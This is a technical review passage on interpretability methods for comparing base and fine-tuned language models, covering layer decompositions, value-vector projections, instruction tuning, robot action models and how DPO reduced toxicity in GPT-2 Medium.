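The coefficient in the example fell by 2.5. To separate the two possible causes, a change in the neuron's key or gate vector and a change in the stream that reaches it, one can run both versions of the layer on the same stream. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, build a whole decomposition on this idea. They write f(x) for everything a layer adds to the stream x, attention and MLP together. As the fine-tuned model processes a prompt, they also apply the base model's version of each layer to the fine-tuned model's stream, which gives two components:

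pre-training component = f_base(x_ft)

fine-tuning component = f_ft(x_ft) − f_base(x_ft)

The two add up to exactly what the fine-tuned layer writes, whatever method of fine-tuning the developers used. The fine-tuning component is the layer's new computation. To find the effect of new input as well, one needs a separate run of the base model, with its own stream x_base:

f_ft(x_ft) − f_base(x_base) = [f_ft(x_ft) − f_base(x_ft)] + [f_base(x_ft) − f_base(x_base)]

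The first bracket is the effect of the changed layer, and the second is the effect of the changed input. The same split works for an MLP layer alone or for one neuron's coefficient, as long as the normalisation before the layer is treated as part of it. If the base model's key and gate, applied to the fine-tuned model's stream, give the example neuron a coefficient of 0.6, then earlier layers caused 2.4 of the drop and the neuron's own input weights caused only 0.1, so the earlier layers are the next place to look.

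The comparison can give a different result on the base model's residual stream than on the fine-tuned model's, because layers are not linear. Suppose fine-tuning makes layer 12 write a new signal and layer 20 respond to it. Layer 20 may then look unchanged on the base model's stream, which lacks the signal, but changed on the fine-tuned model's stream. Running the comparison on both streams reveals such dependencies.

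Nuti and colleagues also show why comparing only the final residual streams is not enough. Their measure, the Tuning Contribution, adds up the fine-tuning components of all layers at the last token, does the same for the pre-training components, and divides the size of the first sum by the two sizes combined. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts that contained several examples of refusals followed by a harmless question. As the number of examples grew, the Tuning Contribution rose, while a measure based on the final streams at first fell. Fine-tuning can therefore contribute more to the model's computation even as the two models' final streams become more similar. The Tuning Contribution can also miss changes, because it adds the components before measuring their size, so opposite changes in two layers cancel. Examining the components layer by layer is a better way to locate a change.

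Scaling the fine-tuning component changes a model's behaviour. Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25 at every layer and tested nine models on 23 sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about personality and opinions. When they chose the factor to raise agreement with the statements, average agreement on held-out questions rose by 1.6% to 5.2%, depending on the model. When they chose it to lower agreement, it fell by 2.8% to 25.2%. Because the factor scales every changed neuron and attention head at once, these results don't show which of them matter.

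### Intervening on the candidates

Once the comparison has identified candidate neurons, the simplest causal test is to patch their fine-tuned coefficients into the base model and see whether the behaviour appears. The reverse test is to restore the base model's coefficients in the fine-tuned model and see whether the behaviour disappears. If the behaviour has several independent causes, the first test may produce it even though the second doesn't remove it.

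Patching doesn't show where the new coefficients came from. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, point out that it overwrites what earlier layers computed, so a patched layer that restores the behaviour may have computed the relevant information itself or only passed it on. They instead swap weights. At selected layers and token positions, the base model uses the fine-tuned model's matrices, while the residual stream computed up to that point is unchanged. They fine-tuned four models on invented facts about films and found, for example, that using the new weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer nearly restored the fine-tuned model's accuracy. With the new weights everywhere except those positions, accuracy was close to zero.

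One could do the same with a single neuron by swapping its key, gate and value vectors one at a time, which would test each term of the split directly. *Weight Patching* (2026) also intervenes on weights, and reports that instruction tuning changed MLP weights more than attention weights in three Llama models. That is a reason to look at neurons first, although a large change in a weight may not have a large effect on the output.

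### Which unembedding matrix?

Every score so far depends on an unembedding matrix, and after fine-tuning there may be two of them. Let x be the final residual stream after normalisation and U the unembedding matrix. The change in the logits is

U_ft x_ft − U_base x_base = U_base(x_ft − x_base) + (U_ft − U_base)x_ft

The first term is the change in the stream, projected through the original matrix. The second is the effect of replacing the original matrix with the new one on the fine-tuned model's stream. When comparing neurons, it makes sense to use U_base for both models, so that any difference between two lists can only come from the vectors, and to report the second term separately. Adapters often leave the unembedding matrix frozen, which makes the second term zero. In models that use one matrix for both input and output, such as GPT-2, retraining that matrix also changes the embeddings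 at the start of the stream.

Full fine-tuning usually alters the unembedding matrix. Wang compared the 291 weight tensors of Llama-3.1-8B, which include this matrix, and found none identical before and after instruction tuning, though that doesn't tell us how large the change is. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied singular value decomposition to the matrix. This breaks it into pairs of directions, one in the residual stream and one over the vocabulary, ordered by strength (the singular value). The vocabulary direction gives each token a score, so it too has a list of top tokens. Miyashita compared these lists for the 30 strongest directions before and after instruction tuning. In Gemma-2-2B they were unchanged. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top tokens of several directions changed from brackets and punctuation to Turkish, Korean and English words. Miyashita concludes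 that post-training remapped Qwen's output layer.

The result for Qwen is less secure than it looks because Miyashita matches singular directions by rank. When two singular values are close, a tiny change to the matrix can mix or swap their directions. For example, in a two-by-two matrix with 20.0 and 19.9 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, replacing the zeros with 0.1 turns both singular directions by about 32 degrees. Qwen's first singular value is 135.43, but its second to twentieth run from 22.88 down to 14.31, an average gap of about 0.48. Miyashita cites the Davis–Kahan theorem to explain why small updates should barely change the main directions, but the theorem's guarantee weakens as the gaps shrink.

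The lists also depend on an arbitrary sign. Reversing both directions in a singular pair leaves the matrix the same, and Miyashita's code takes the highest-scoring tokens without fixing the sign. If a direction has brackets at one end and foreign words at the other, a flip would look exactly like a remapping, and it would also change his score for how closely the top tokens cluster. The Gemma result is more reliable. Two of its directions have singular values of 39.01 and 38.86, close enough for a small change in the matrix to mix them, yet their lists stayed the same, which suggests that Gemma's matrix hardly changed.

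Measuring the size of U_ft − U_base relative to U_base, and the cosine between each token's old and new rows, would settle the question for Qwen. Comparing the space spanned by the top 20 directions, instead of the individual directions, would also avoid most of the mixing. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) measured the change directly in reward models, which score texts instead of writing them and have a single readout vector in place of the unembedding matrix. It measured how far fine-tuning turned and displaced that vector, and found it essentially unchanged.

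Some models no longer have an output matrix after fine-tuning. One example is DPR, a dense retriever, which turns questions and passages into vectors so that a question lies near the passages that answer it. Its developers made it by fine-tuning the language model BERT without using BERT's output head. In *What Are You Token About?*, Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) passed DPR's vectors through that original head. Of the tokens that a question shared with its correct passage, leaving out very common words, 63% were in the top 20 for the question vector and 53% were in the top 20 for the passage vector, compared with 16% and 8% for BERT before this training. The rise is partly because BERT had never learned to sum up a whole text in one vector, but it also shows that much of what fine-tuning added could be read through a head that wasn't used during fine-tuning.

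This doesn't always work as well. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) applies the same idea to embeddings from newer language models. For one Llama-based embedding, the top tokens were "the", a comma and "a". Words such as "activations" and "representations" appeared only after filtering.

### Controls

Geva and colleagues used matched random vectors to show how many themes people find in noise. A comparison of two models also needs a control, made from random changes. One can add to each base value vector a random vector with the same norm as its actual change, then count how many of its top tokens are replaced. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) reports that 75.4% of the key vectors in Llama 3.1 8B kept the same top token after instruction tuning. Without such a control, we cannot tell whether the top token changed in the other quarter because of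 something the model learned or because two tokens were nearly tied. Random changes are also unlikely to favour one theme across many neurons, so a consistent shift towards apologies, for example, would stand out.

A second fine-tune on unrelated data shows which changes come from further training in general. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* includes such a control. For part of their analysis, Nief and colleagues use a stricter one, a model trained on sentences with the same structure as the main training set but without the facts under test. Subtracting its changes also removes the effects of format and style, leaving those that depend on the facts. The control should use the same number of steps and learning rate as the main fine-tune, because otherwise one model's weights may change more just because of those settings.

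The comparison should run both models on the same prompt and continuation. If each model writes its own continuation, their inputs differ from the first word on which they disagree, and every later difference in coefficients reflects both the weights and the words. A fine-tuned model that has just written "Sorry" will activate different neurons from a base model that has just written "Sure", even if their MLP weights are identical. Running the comparison once on the base model's continuation and once on the fine-tuned model's shows whether the conclusions depend on which model wrote the text.

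It also helps to apply the logit lens to each model separately before applying it to the difference between them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the activation difference over 10,000 samples of unrelated text and passes it through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. It does the same with each model's average activations. A word that already ranks high for the base model probably comes from the text or the lens rather than from fine-tuning.

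Finally, neurons should be evaluated on different prompts from those used to select them. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) finds that neuron activation patterns differ little between pre-trained and fine-tuned models in three model families. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so even if most barely change, some will show a large difference on any given prompt by chance. Neurons selected for large differences will show smaller ones on new prompts, and only the new measurements give a fair estimate of their effect.

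## Do value vectors promote different words after fine-tuning?

The words that value vectors promote usually change very little after fine-tuning, and the size of the change depends on what the training makes the model output. The clearest changes come from fine-tuning on a small set of unusual tokens, such as the codes that move a robot arm. Instruction tuning shifts the themes of MLP layers by about two percentage points at most. When researchers trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews, the changes to its value vectors didn't correspond to any recognisable words, although the changes to its key vectors did.

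### Classifying film reviews

If a value vector barely moves, its top tokens are almost the same before and after fine-tuning, and comparing the two lists reveals little. Because projection is linear, one can project the difference between the two vectors instead:

U(v_ft − v_base) = U v_ft − U v_base

The resulting list ranks tokens by how much their scores rose, even if the rise was small. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) made such lists for every group of weights in the top three layers of the 12-layer GPT-2, after fine-tuning those layers on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. They replaced the unembedding matrix with a new classification head, which has one weight vector per label. A label's score is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream.

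They sampled four difference vectors per group of weights from each layer and judged by eye whether the top tokens related to sentiment. They checked both ends of each token list, since a change can raise or lower a token's score.

| Weights | Role | Readable changes per layer |
|---|---|---|
| MLP key vectors | read from the stream | 4 of 4 |
| Attention query, key and value matrices | read from the stream | 2 to 4 of 4 |
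| MLP value vectors | write to the stream | 0 of 4 |
| Attention output matrix | write to the stream | 0 of 4 |

One key vector in the lowest of the three layers had moved towards "amazing", "movies" and "wonderful". The change to another key vector, in the top layer, had "pointless", "useless" and "lame" at one end and "cherish" and "friendships" at the other. Dar and colleagues didn't compare these results with random vectors, and some of the lists they counted reflect the style of online reviews ("kinda", "alot", "tho") as much as opinion. But lenient judging would have inflated the counts for all the weights, so it can't explain why all 12 key vectors passed while all 12 value vectors failed.

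### Why only the key vectors changed readably

Dar and colleagues call the split curious and leave it unexplained. A likely reason comes from Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, who worked out what a single step of training does to an MLP layer. Let x_n be the layer's input at position n, and g_n the gradient at its output, meaning the direction in which a change to that output would raise the loss fastest. With a learning rate η, the step changes neuron i by

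Δk_i = −η Σ_n c_in x_n

Δv_i = −η Σ_n m_in g_n

where m_in is the neuron's coefficient at position n and c_in is another number that depends on the neuron and the position. The change to a key vector is therefore a weighted sum of inputs that the layer received during training. The change to a value vector is a weighted sum of error signals. Katz and colleagues call this "imprint and shift". In their example, they train a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". The change to the key vectors projects to "team", which reflects what the layer had in its input, while the value vectors shift towards "Paris".

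The error signal depends on the output layer. In ordinary language-model training, if t is the correct next token and we ignore normalisation, the signal at the end of the residual stream is

−g = u_t − Σ_w p_w u_w

where the u's are rows of the unembedding matrix and p_w is the probability the model gave to token w. A value vector with a positive coefficient moves towards the row of the correct token and away from the rows of tokens the model expected. One with a negative coefficient moves the opposite way, which also makes its contribution favour the correct token. The same signal reaches earlier layers directly along the residual stream, together with other signals that come back through the later layers.

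With a classification head, the signal for a positive review is instead

−g = (1 − p_pos)(h_pos − h_neg)

where h_pos and h_neg are the head's two weight vectors. No unembedding row appears in it, so nothing pushes the value vectors towards particular words unless the head's own direction happens to correspond to words. The key vectors still accumulate inputs, and in the upper layers of GPT-2 the stream on a film review largely holds predictions of film-review words. Positive and negative reviews also enter a key vector's sum with opposite signs, because the error signal reverses. This would explain why praise and complaint often sit at opposite ends of the same list.

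The classification head complicates this, because Dar and colleagues projected it too and found that it does correspond to words. The vector for the negative label has "lame", "bland" and "mediocre" near the top, and the one for the positive label has "passions", "cherish" and "loves" among many word fragments. If value vectors move along h_pos − h_neg, some of these words should appear in their changes too. A possible explanation is that a new head normally starts from random weights. The head's learned change is a sum of residual-stream vectors, so it can be read as words for the same reason as the keys' changes, but the value vectors' changes depend on the whole head, including its random starting weights. Dar and colleagues call what they projected the head's "finetuning vector", which may mean only the learned change. Projecting the value vectors' changes onto the head's full direction,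 instead of onto the vocabulary, would test this.

The formula also affects how much evidence the zeros provide. In the last layer, fine-tuning moves every value vector along nearly the same line, by an amount that depends on the vector's coefficients, so the four vectors sampled there count as little more than one observation.

A second experiment by Dar and colleagues also suggests that the fine-tuned layers respond to something close to vocabulary. They took residual-stream vectors from the larger, 24-layer GPT-2, converted them into scores over the vocabulary, and converted those scores into vectors of the smaller model's width. They then fed the results to the three fine-tuned layers without further training. With vectors from the larger model's upper layers, three of 11 random runs reached about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The other eight did no better than chance,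 so the conversion loses a lot of information.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning still uses the unembedding matrix, so its error signals do point towards words. In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared two chat models of about seven billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, with their respective base models, LLaMA and Mistral. They considered single value vectors too polysemantic to interpret, so they looked at each layer's principal directions, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the layer's value vectors vary along them.

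For each of the first 300 directions in a layer, they found the 15 words with the highest projections, considering only whole words from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) then summarised each list in a short description, or answered "Cannot Tell" if no theme covered more than half the words. It used only the description to label each concept with the tasks it could serve and one of four linguistic levels. The table shows the percentage of concepts with each label. The task percentages add up to more than 100 because a concept can have several task labels.

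| Label | LLaMA | Vicuna | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 51.47 | 53.50 | 54.10 | 53.53 |
| Coding | 28.64 | 29.45 | 29.72 | 31.90 |
| Mathematics | 5.04 | 5.21 | 4.75 | 5.31 |
| Translation | 26.27 | 25.30 | 24.07 | 23.33 |
| Phonology | 1.15 | 1.18 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Morphology | 16.83 | 17.16 | 19.44 | 19.08 |
| Syntax | 7.52 | 7.16 | 5.20 | 5.89 |
| Semantics | 74.66 | 74.70 | 74.91 | 74.51 |

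Wu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning rotates the MLP layers' pre-trained knowledge towards the tasks users ask for, without moving it between linguistic levels. In the LLaMA pair, writing and coding rise and translation falls, all significantly (p < 0.05). In the Mistral pair, only coding and mathematics change significantly, and writing falls slightly. Coding is the only task that rises significantly in both pairs. No linguistic level changes significantly in either.

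These shifts are small. With 300 directions in each of 32 layers, the rise of 0.81 percentage points for coding in Vicuna amounts to at most 78 of the 9,600 directions. Wu and colleagues ran the labelling five times, and the quoted spread seems to come from those runs, so a low p-value means that ChatGPT would probably find the same difference if it labelled the directions again. It isn't evidence that another instruction-tuned version of LLaMA would show the same difference. The table also involves 16 tests, and only the coding result for Mistral, with a p-value of 0.000014, would remain significant after a strict correction for that number.

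The labels are unreliable. ChatGPT tended to judge almost every concept useful for writing, so Wu and colleagues split writing into three narrower tasks and merged them afterwards. The prompt for linguistic levels gives medical abbreviations as an example of semantics and web addresses as an example of morphology, but in the published results for Vicuna's last layer, a direction described as "medical abbreviations" is labelled morphology and one described as "URLs and web-related terms" is labelled semantics. Such mistakes affect the base and tuned models alike, so they should mostly cancel when one model's results are subtracted from the other's. But when the remaining difference is about one percentage point, a slight change in how ChatGPT words its descriptions could produce it.

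The layer-by-layer results are also less consistent than the totals. Wu and colleagues list the words whose frequency in ChatGPT's descriptions changed most after tuning. "Programming" became more frequent in three groups of Vicuna's layers and less frequent in four others. In the last four layers, the words that became more frequent included "rhyming", "sound" and "letter", which have little to do with what users usually ask for.

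### Did the directions rotate?

Wu and colleagues infer rotation from label counts and do not measure any angles. The counts could stay the same even if every direction turned, as long as the new directions had similar themes, and they could change even if the value vectors hardly moved. The first 300 directions cover only 22.49% of the variance in Vicuna's value vectors, or about 0.07% each, and it takes almost half of the 4,096 directions to reach 80%. Because the variance is spread so evenly, neighbouring directions are nearly tied in strength. Near-ties and arbitrary signs therefore cause problems here too, as they do in Miyashita's comparison of output matrices. Wu and colleagues also read only one end of each direction.

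*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* gives reason to be wary of reading early layers through the unembedding matrix. Avrahamy and colleagues restrict their projections in Llama to layers 18 and 22, where the residual stream is best aligned with that matrix. The averages in Wu's table, however, cover all 32 layers. ChatGPT could describe more of the directions in deeper layers, peaking at 91.67% for the 30 strongest directions in layers 24 to 28, which suggests that many of the word lists from early layers were close to noise.

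More recent studies measure the geometry of the weights directly. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) compares a weight matrix's singular vectors before and after fine-tuning, using the absolute cosine between each matching pair. The absolute value removes the arbitrary sign, but near-ties between singular values remain a problem. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) uses the same decomposition to test whether supervised fine-tuning harms generalisation by rotating the main singular directions rather than shrinking their singular values.

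Fine-tuning can change the strength of a direction as well as the direction itself. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on 170,000 common-sense questions and found that the largest singular values consistently grew, while the rest barely changed. A direction that only grows stronger keeps its word list, so counting labels wouldn't detect the change.

The strongest case for projecting differences comes from a vision model. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) studies the matrices that determine what the attention heads write in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The singular vectors of these matrices stayed very stable under every fine-tuning method tested. But the singular vectors of the difference between the old and new matrices were mostly related to the training data, as judged by a language model. After fine-tuning on pictures of flowers,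 for example, the strongest ones matched "alpine flowers" and "oriental photinia". A small change to a matrix can therefore have a clear theme even when the matrix's own singular vectors barely change.

The output layer may again explain the apparent conflict between this result and the unreadable attention outputs in GPT-2. CLIP classifiers often use text embeddings of the class names as the head. If this one did, the error signals pointed towards flower names from the start, whereas GPT-2's new head had no such link to words.

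### Robot actions

Fine-tuning a model to control robots does change its value vectors' word lists. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers usually build one from a model trained on images and text, and repurpose a small set of rarely used tokens to represent movements. After fine-tuning, the model outputs only these action tokens.

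*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* examines two stages of this training, the first of which turned the image-and-text model PaliGemma into the robot model π0. Häon, Stocking and colleagues took ten random value vectors from each of the 18 layers of both models and looked for themes using the same four-token rule as Geva and colleagues. They found themes at similar rates in both models. One vector in π0's last layer still had Spanish first names at the top of its list, even though the model never outputs a name. After fine-tuning, action tokens appeared in the lists at every layer. They usually made up a few percent of the top 100 tokens, and their share was largest at the last layer.

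The second comparison is closer to ordinary fine-tuning, because the base model already produced actions. Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST, a version of π0, with a copy fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. They counted how often each token appeared in the top 100 tokens of any value vector, and used a standard two-proportion test to find tokens whose share had changed. Action tokens accounted for almost all of the most significant changes. Some became much more common and others much rarer, so the fairly even distribution over action tokens became specialised. This matches Katz's formula, which predicts that fine-tuning promotes the tokens that occur in the demonstrations and suppresses those the model wrongly expected.

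The changed lists don't prove that the value vectors moved. Häon and colleagues project the vectors through each model's own output matrix, and if fine-tuning changed that matrix, the rows for action tokens would probably have changed most. A longer row for one action token would raise its score in every value vector that already points towards it, producing the same pattern of a few tokens rising or falling across many lists. Using the base model's matrix for both models would rule this out. The significance test also treats appearances in different lists as independent, which makes these shared shifts look more certain than they are.

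Words from the written instructions changed far less. Häon and colleagues took the 200 most frequent tokens in DROID's instructions and found that most appeared more often in the fine-tuned model's lists, on average 1.2 times as often as before. They suggest that reading instructions helps to keep these words in the value vectors although the model never outputs them. The increase is only weak evidence for this. The average z-score was 1.0, about half the threshold for a single token to be significant at the usual 5% level. An average of ratios can also easily exceed 1. For example, if one token's count doubles and another's halves, the average is 1.25. A comparison with equally common words that do not occur in the instructions would show how much of the rise is related to the instructions.

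The old words in the value vectors can still affect what the robot does. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST on their own robot arm, then picked six value vectors with "low" among the top tokens and set their coefficients to 10. Over ten runs, the arm carried a toy penguin along a lower path than without the change, while a random set of six vectors made little difference. Six vectors for "slow" and "safe" likewise made the model's predicted movements smaller. The corresponding vectors for "high" and "fast" had almost no effect, perhaps because the robot already moved high and fast by default. We can't be sure that the ordinary words explain the successful cases, because one of the six vectors for slow movement has four action tokens in its top ten, so raising its coefficient also directly makes particular movements more likely.

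### Which kinds of fine-tuning leave a mark

Katz's formula may explain why the film-review, instruction-tuning and robot results differ. Every training example pushes the value vectors towards its own correct token. If the same few tokens are correct repeatedly, as with robot actions, the pushes add up until those tokens enter the top of many lists. If the correct tokens are as varied as those in instruction data, the pushes point in many directions and partly cancel. With a new classification head, there may be no push towards words at all. If this explanation is right, a model trained to begin every refusal with "Sorry" should show a clear shift towards that word, while general instruction tuning should not. This remains a hypothesis because no one has yet compared these cases in one model with the same number of training steps, and the formula describes a single step of plain gradient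 descent.

It also doesn't cover every case where particular words matter. For example, DPO made GPT-2 less likely to produce abusive words but barely changed its value vectors.

Fine-tuning may also mainly change the weights that read from the residual stream. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) trained LoRA adapters for text classification with and without written explanations in the training data. The two sets of adapters differed most in the attention query matrix, followed by the MLP gate and key matrices, and relatively little in the attention output matrix. Dar and colleagues also found readable changes in weights that read from the residual stream, but comparing the sizes of changes can't show whether they correspond to words. Such comparisons also need to use the product BA that an adapter adds to a weight matrix. Han, Neri and colleagues point out in *W2T* (2026) that infinitely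 many pairs of B and A give the same product, so two adapters can have very different factors and do exactly the same thing.

Han and colleagues also show that weights can carry information about a fine-tune without anyone reading words from them. They convert each adapter to a standard form that is the same for all equivalent factor pairs, then train a separate network on that form to predict the adapter's attributes and performance from the weights alone. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) take the view that weight changes are not generally interpretable by inspection. They train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe in plain language how it has changed, and report accurate descriptions in two tests, one on hidden behaviours and one on newly learned facts.

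## How did GPT-2 become less toxic while its toxic value vectors stayed the same?

After DPO, the neurons that promote abusive words in GPT-2 Medium were less active, although their value vectors had barely changed. Lee and colleagues (2024) attribute this to a small, consistent shift in the residual stream that reaches those neurons. Their evidence that the value vectors stayed nearly the same is convincing, but their account of where the shift comes from is less secure because they compared the directions of the changes and not their sizes.

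### Finding the toxic neurons

Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic. Its input was the final layer's residual stream, averaged over all positions in the comment. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, but how good that is depends on the share of toxic comments. If one in ten were toxic, a classifier that labelled every comment non-toxic would score 90%. Swear words rank at the top when the probe's direction is projected onto the vocabulary, which is better evidence that the probe captures toxicity.

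GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 value vectors. Lee and colleagues ranked them by cosine similarity with the probe and kept the top 128 as their toxic value vectors. The lists of top tokens cover several kinds of language:

| Layer | Neuron | Some of the top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 770 | swear words, "garbage", "trash" |
| 12 | 771 | "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant" |
| 18 | 2669 | "whining", "idiots", "smug" |
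| 16 | 255 | "disgrace", "shameful", "unacceptable" |

Someone condemning abuse might use the words in the last row as readily as someone being abusive. The probe picks up whatever tends to occur in toxic comments, which includes more than abuse.

To test whether these vectors affect the output, Lee and colleagues had the model continue 1,199 prompts known to elicit extremely toxic text while they subtracted a multiple of one vector from the residual stream at the last layer. They repeated this with the probe and with the main direction shared by the 128 vectors, found by singular value decomposition. They chose each multiple so that perplexity roughly matched that of the DPO model, and scored the continuations for toxicity with the Perspective API.

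| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Medium | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Minus the value vector of neuron 770 | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Minus the main shared direction | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| Minus the probe | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |

Subtracting a single value vector achieves 60% of the reduction in toxicity that DPO does, but it doesn't reproduce the effect of making that neuron less active. The neuron writes its vector only when the text activates it, whereas the intervention subtracts the same amount at every position. At the last layer, this lowers the logits of the vector's top tokens by nearly fixed amounts, much like penalizing a fixed list of words. The result confirms that the vector's direction corresponds to abusive words, but it doesn't show that the neuron is responsible for 60% of DPO's effect. Yang and colleagues later found that toxic neurons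 account for less than half of that effect. The comparison also lacks a control that subtracts a random vector and raises perplexity by the same amount, which would show how much of the drop comes from disturbing the model in general.

### The DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a way to train on preferences without first building a separate reward model. Each training example has a prompt w, a preferred continuation y₊ and a rejected continuation y₋. Let π(y | w) be the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, and π_ref(y | w) the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. Then

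P = π(y₊ | w) / π_ref(y₊ | w)

N = π(y₋ | w) / π_ref(y₋ | w)

loss = −log S(z), where z = β log P − β log N

S is the logistic function, S(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. P measures how much more likely the preferred continuation has become since the start of training, and N does the same for the rejected one. The margin is z = β(log P − log N), where β is a constant. The loss falls as the margin grows, which can happen even if both continuations become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

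*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives the gradient. For one pair, plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to

β × S(−z) × (∇ log π(y₊ | w) − ∇ log π(y₋ | w))

The bracketed term is the direction that makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely. S(−z) scales the update from each pair. It starts at 0.5, because the two models are identical at first and the margin z is zero, and it shrinks as the margin grows. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1. If training has made the preferred text 148 times (e⁵) as likely as it was at first and the rejected text 1/148 as likely, the margin is 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1 and S(−z) has fallen to 0.27. With a larger β, it would shrink sooner.

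Lee and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The preferred continuation was the text GPT-2 writes when it always picks the most likely token. They produced the rejected continuation with PPLM, a method that adjusts a model's activations during generation so that its text scores higher on a chosen classifier, in this case the toxicity probe. This gave 24,576 pairs, though they report that training converged after about 6,700.

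The same probe selected the toxic neurons and shaped the texts that DPO trained against. One would expect training on such data to shift the model away from the probe's direction, and toxic neurons may matter more here than they would with preferences collected from people. The fall in toxicity was measured with the Perspective API, a separate classifier, so that result is not circular.

### One swear word, layer by layer

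Lee and colleagues used the logit lens to see where in the network the change appears. They took 295 prompts for which GPT-2's most likely next token was one particular swear word, and plotted that word's average probability after every attention and MLP step. In the original model, the largest increases all came at MLP layers. After DPO, the probability rose far less.

The choice of prompts exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The original model ranked the swear word first on all 295, so almost any change to the model would tend to lower that word's average probability. Comparison with a model fine-tuned on unrelated text would help measure how much of the gap comes from this selection. Plotting probabilities also makes moderate logit changes look large, since lowering a token's logit by 1 can reduce its probability from 0.4 to 0.2.

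DPO lowered the swear word's rank, but the word stayed among the model's top four predictions for both of these prompts. For "Holy", the original model ranked the swear word first. After DPO, the model ranked "cow" first and the swear word fourth. For "You are such a piece of", the swear word fell from first to third, and "work" became the top token.

### How the neurons became less active

After DPO, every group of weights in GPT-2 Medium, including the toxic neurons' key and value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. With the same input, these neurons would therefore behave much as before. But their average coefficients fell on the 1,199 toxic prompts. Lee and colleagues averaged them over 20 tokens that each model generated itself, so the DPO model's less toxic text could account for part of the drop.

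Their explanation for the drop is geometric. A GPT-2 neuron's coefficient is positive when the dot product of its key vector with the normalised stream, plus a learned bias, is positive. The inputs that meet this condition fill everything on one side of a flat boundary, which Lee and colleagues call the neuron's activation region. They propose that DPO moves the stream out of the toxic neurons' regions. To measure the movement, they subtract the original model's stream from the DPO model's stream at the same layer, after attention and before the MLP:

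δ = x_DPO − x_GPT-2

A plot of layer 19, where neuron 770 sits, places streams from both models along the average δ, which is the mean difference between the two models' streams, and along the main direction in which the streams vary. The DPO streams were consistently further along the average δ, and fewer of them activated neuron 770. The evidence is the shift's consistency from prompt to prompt, not the gap between the two groups, because plotting groups along the difference between their averages always separates the averages. The plot still shows only a correlation. Adding the average δ to the original model's stream would test whether this shift is enough to turn the neuron off.

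To find where the shift comes from, Lee and colleagues compared δ at layer 19 with the change in each value vector in the earlier layers. They were surprised to find that most value vectors had moved in the direction opposite to δ, especially in the layers just before layer 19. This happens because most GPT-2 neurons are inactive on a given text, and an inactive neuron's coefficient is usually slightly negative rather than zero. The negative coefficient reverses the change in the value vector, so the neuron's contribution moves in the direction of δ.

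Suppose 1,000 neurons each have a coefficient of −0.05, and training shifts each value vector by −0.01 along some direction. Each neuron then adds −0.05 × −0.01 = 0.0005 in that direction, and together they add 0.5. No single value vector has changed enough to noticeably alter its list of top tokens. Lee and colleagues call the total an offset. It lets the residual stream bypass the toxic regions even though each weight barely changes. Lee and colleagues also confirmed that the model's old behaviour can be restored without retraining, because the toxic neurons are still there.

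The reversal follows from the formula of Katz and colleagues. A training step changes a value vector in proportion to the neuron's coefficient m, and the neuron multiplies that change by m again when it writes to the stream, so its contribution changes in proportion to m². Under plain gradient descent, an inactive neuron with a coefficient of −0.05 would add 1/400 as much to the offset as a neuron with a coefficient of 1. But Lee and colleagues used RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. The inactive neuron then adds about 1/20 as much as the active one, and there are many more inactive neurons than active ones. The optimiser may therefore partly explain why the offset is spread over so many inactive neurons.

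The published version of the study adds Llama 2 7B, whose MLP layers are gated. Lee and colleagues report that its weights also barely changed, but that the gates turn off the toxic value vectors. The mechanism may be much the same, because gates whose vectors have hardly moved will close mainly if their input has changed. But the argument about slightly negative coefficients doesn't apply here, because coefficients in a gated layer can be strongly negative.

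### Are the changes large enough?

A cosine similarity of 0.99 sounds like no change at all, but it leaves room for a considerable one. If a vector keeps its length and turns until its cosine with the old vector is 0.99, the difference between the two is

√(2 − 2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14

or 14% of the vector's length. The cosine similarity alone therefore doesn't establish that the value vectors "do not change", as Lee and colleagues put it.

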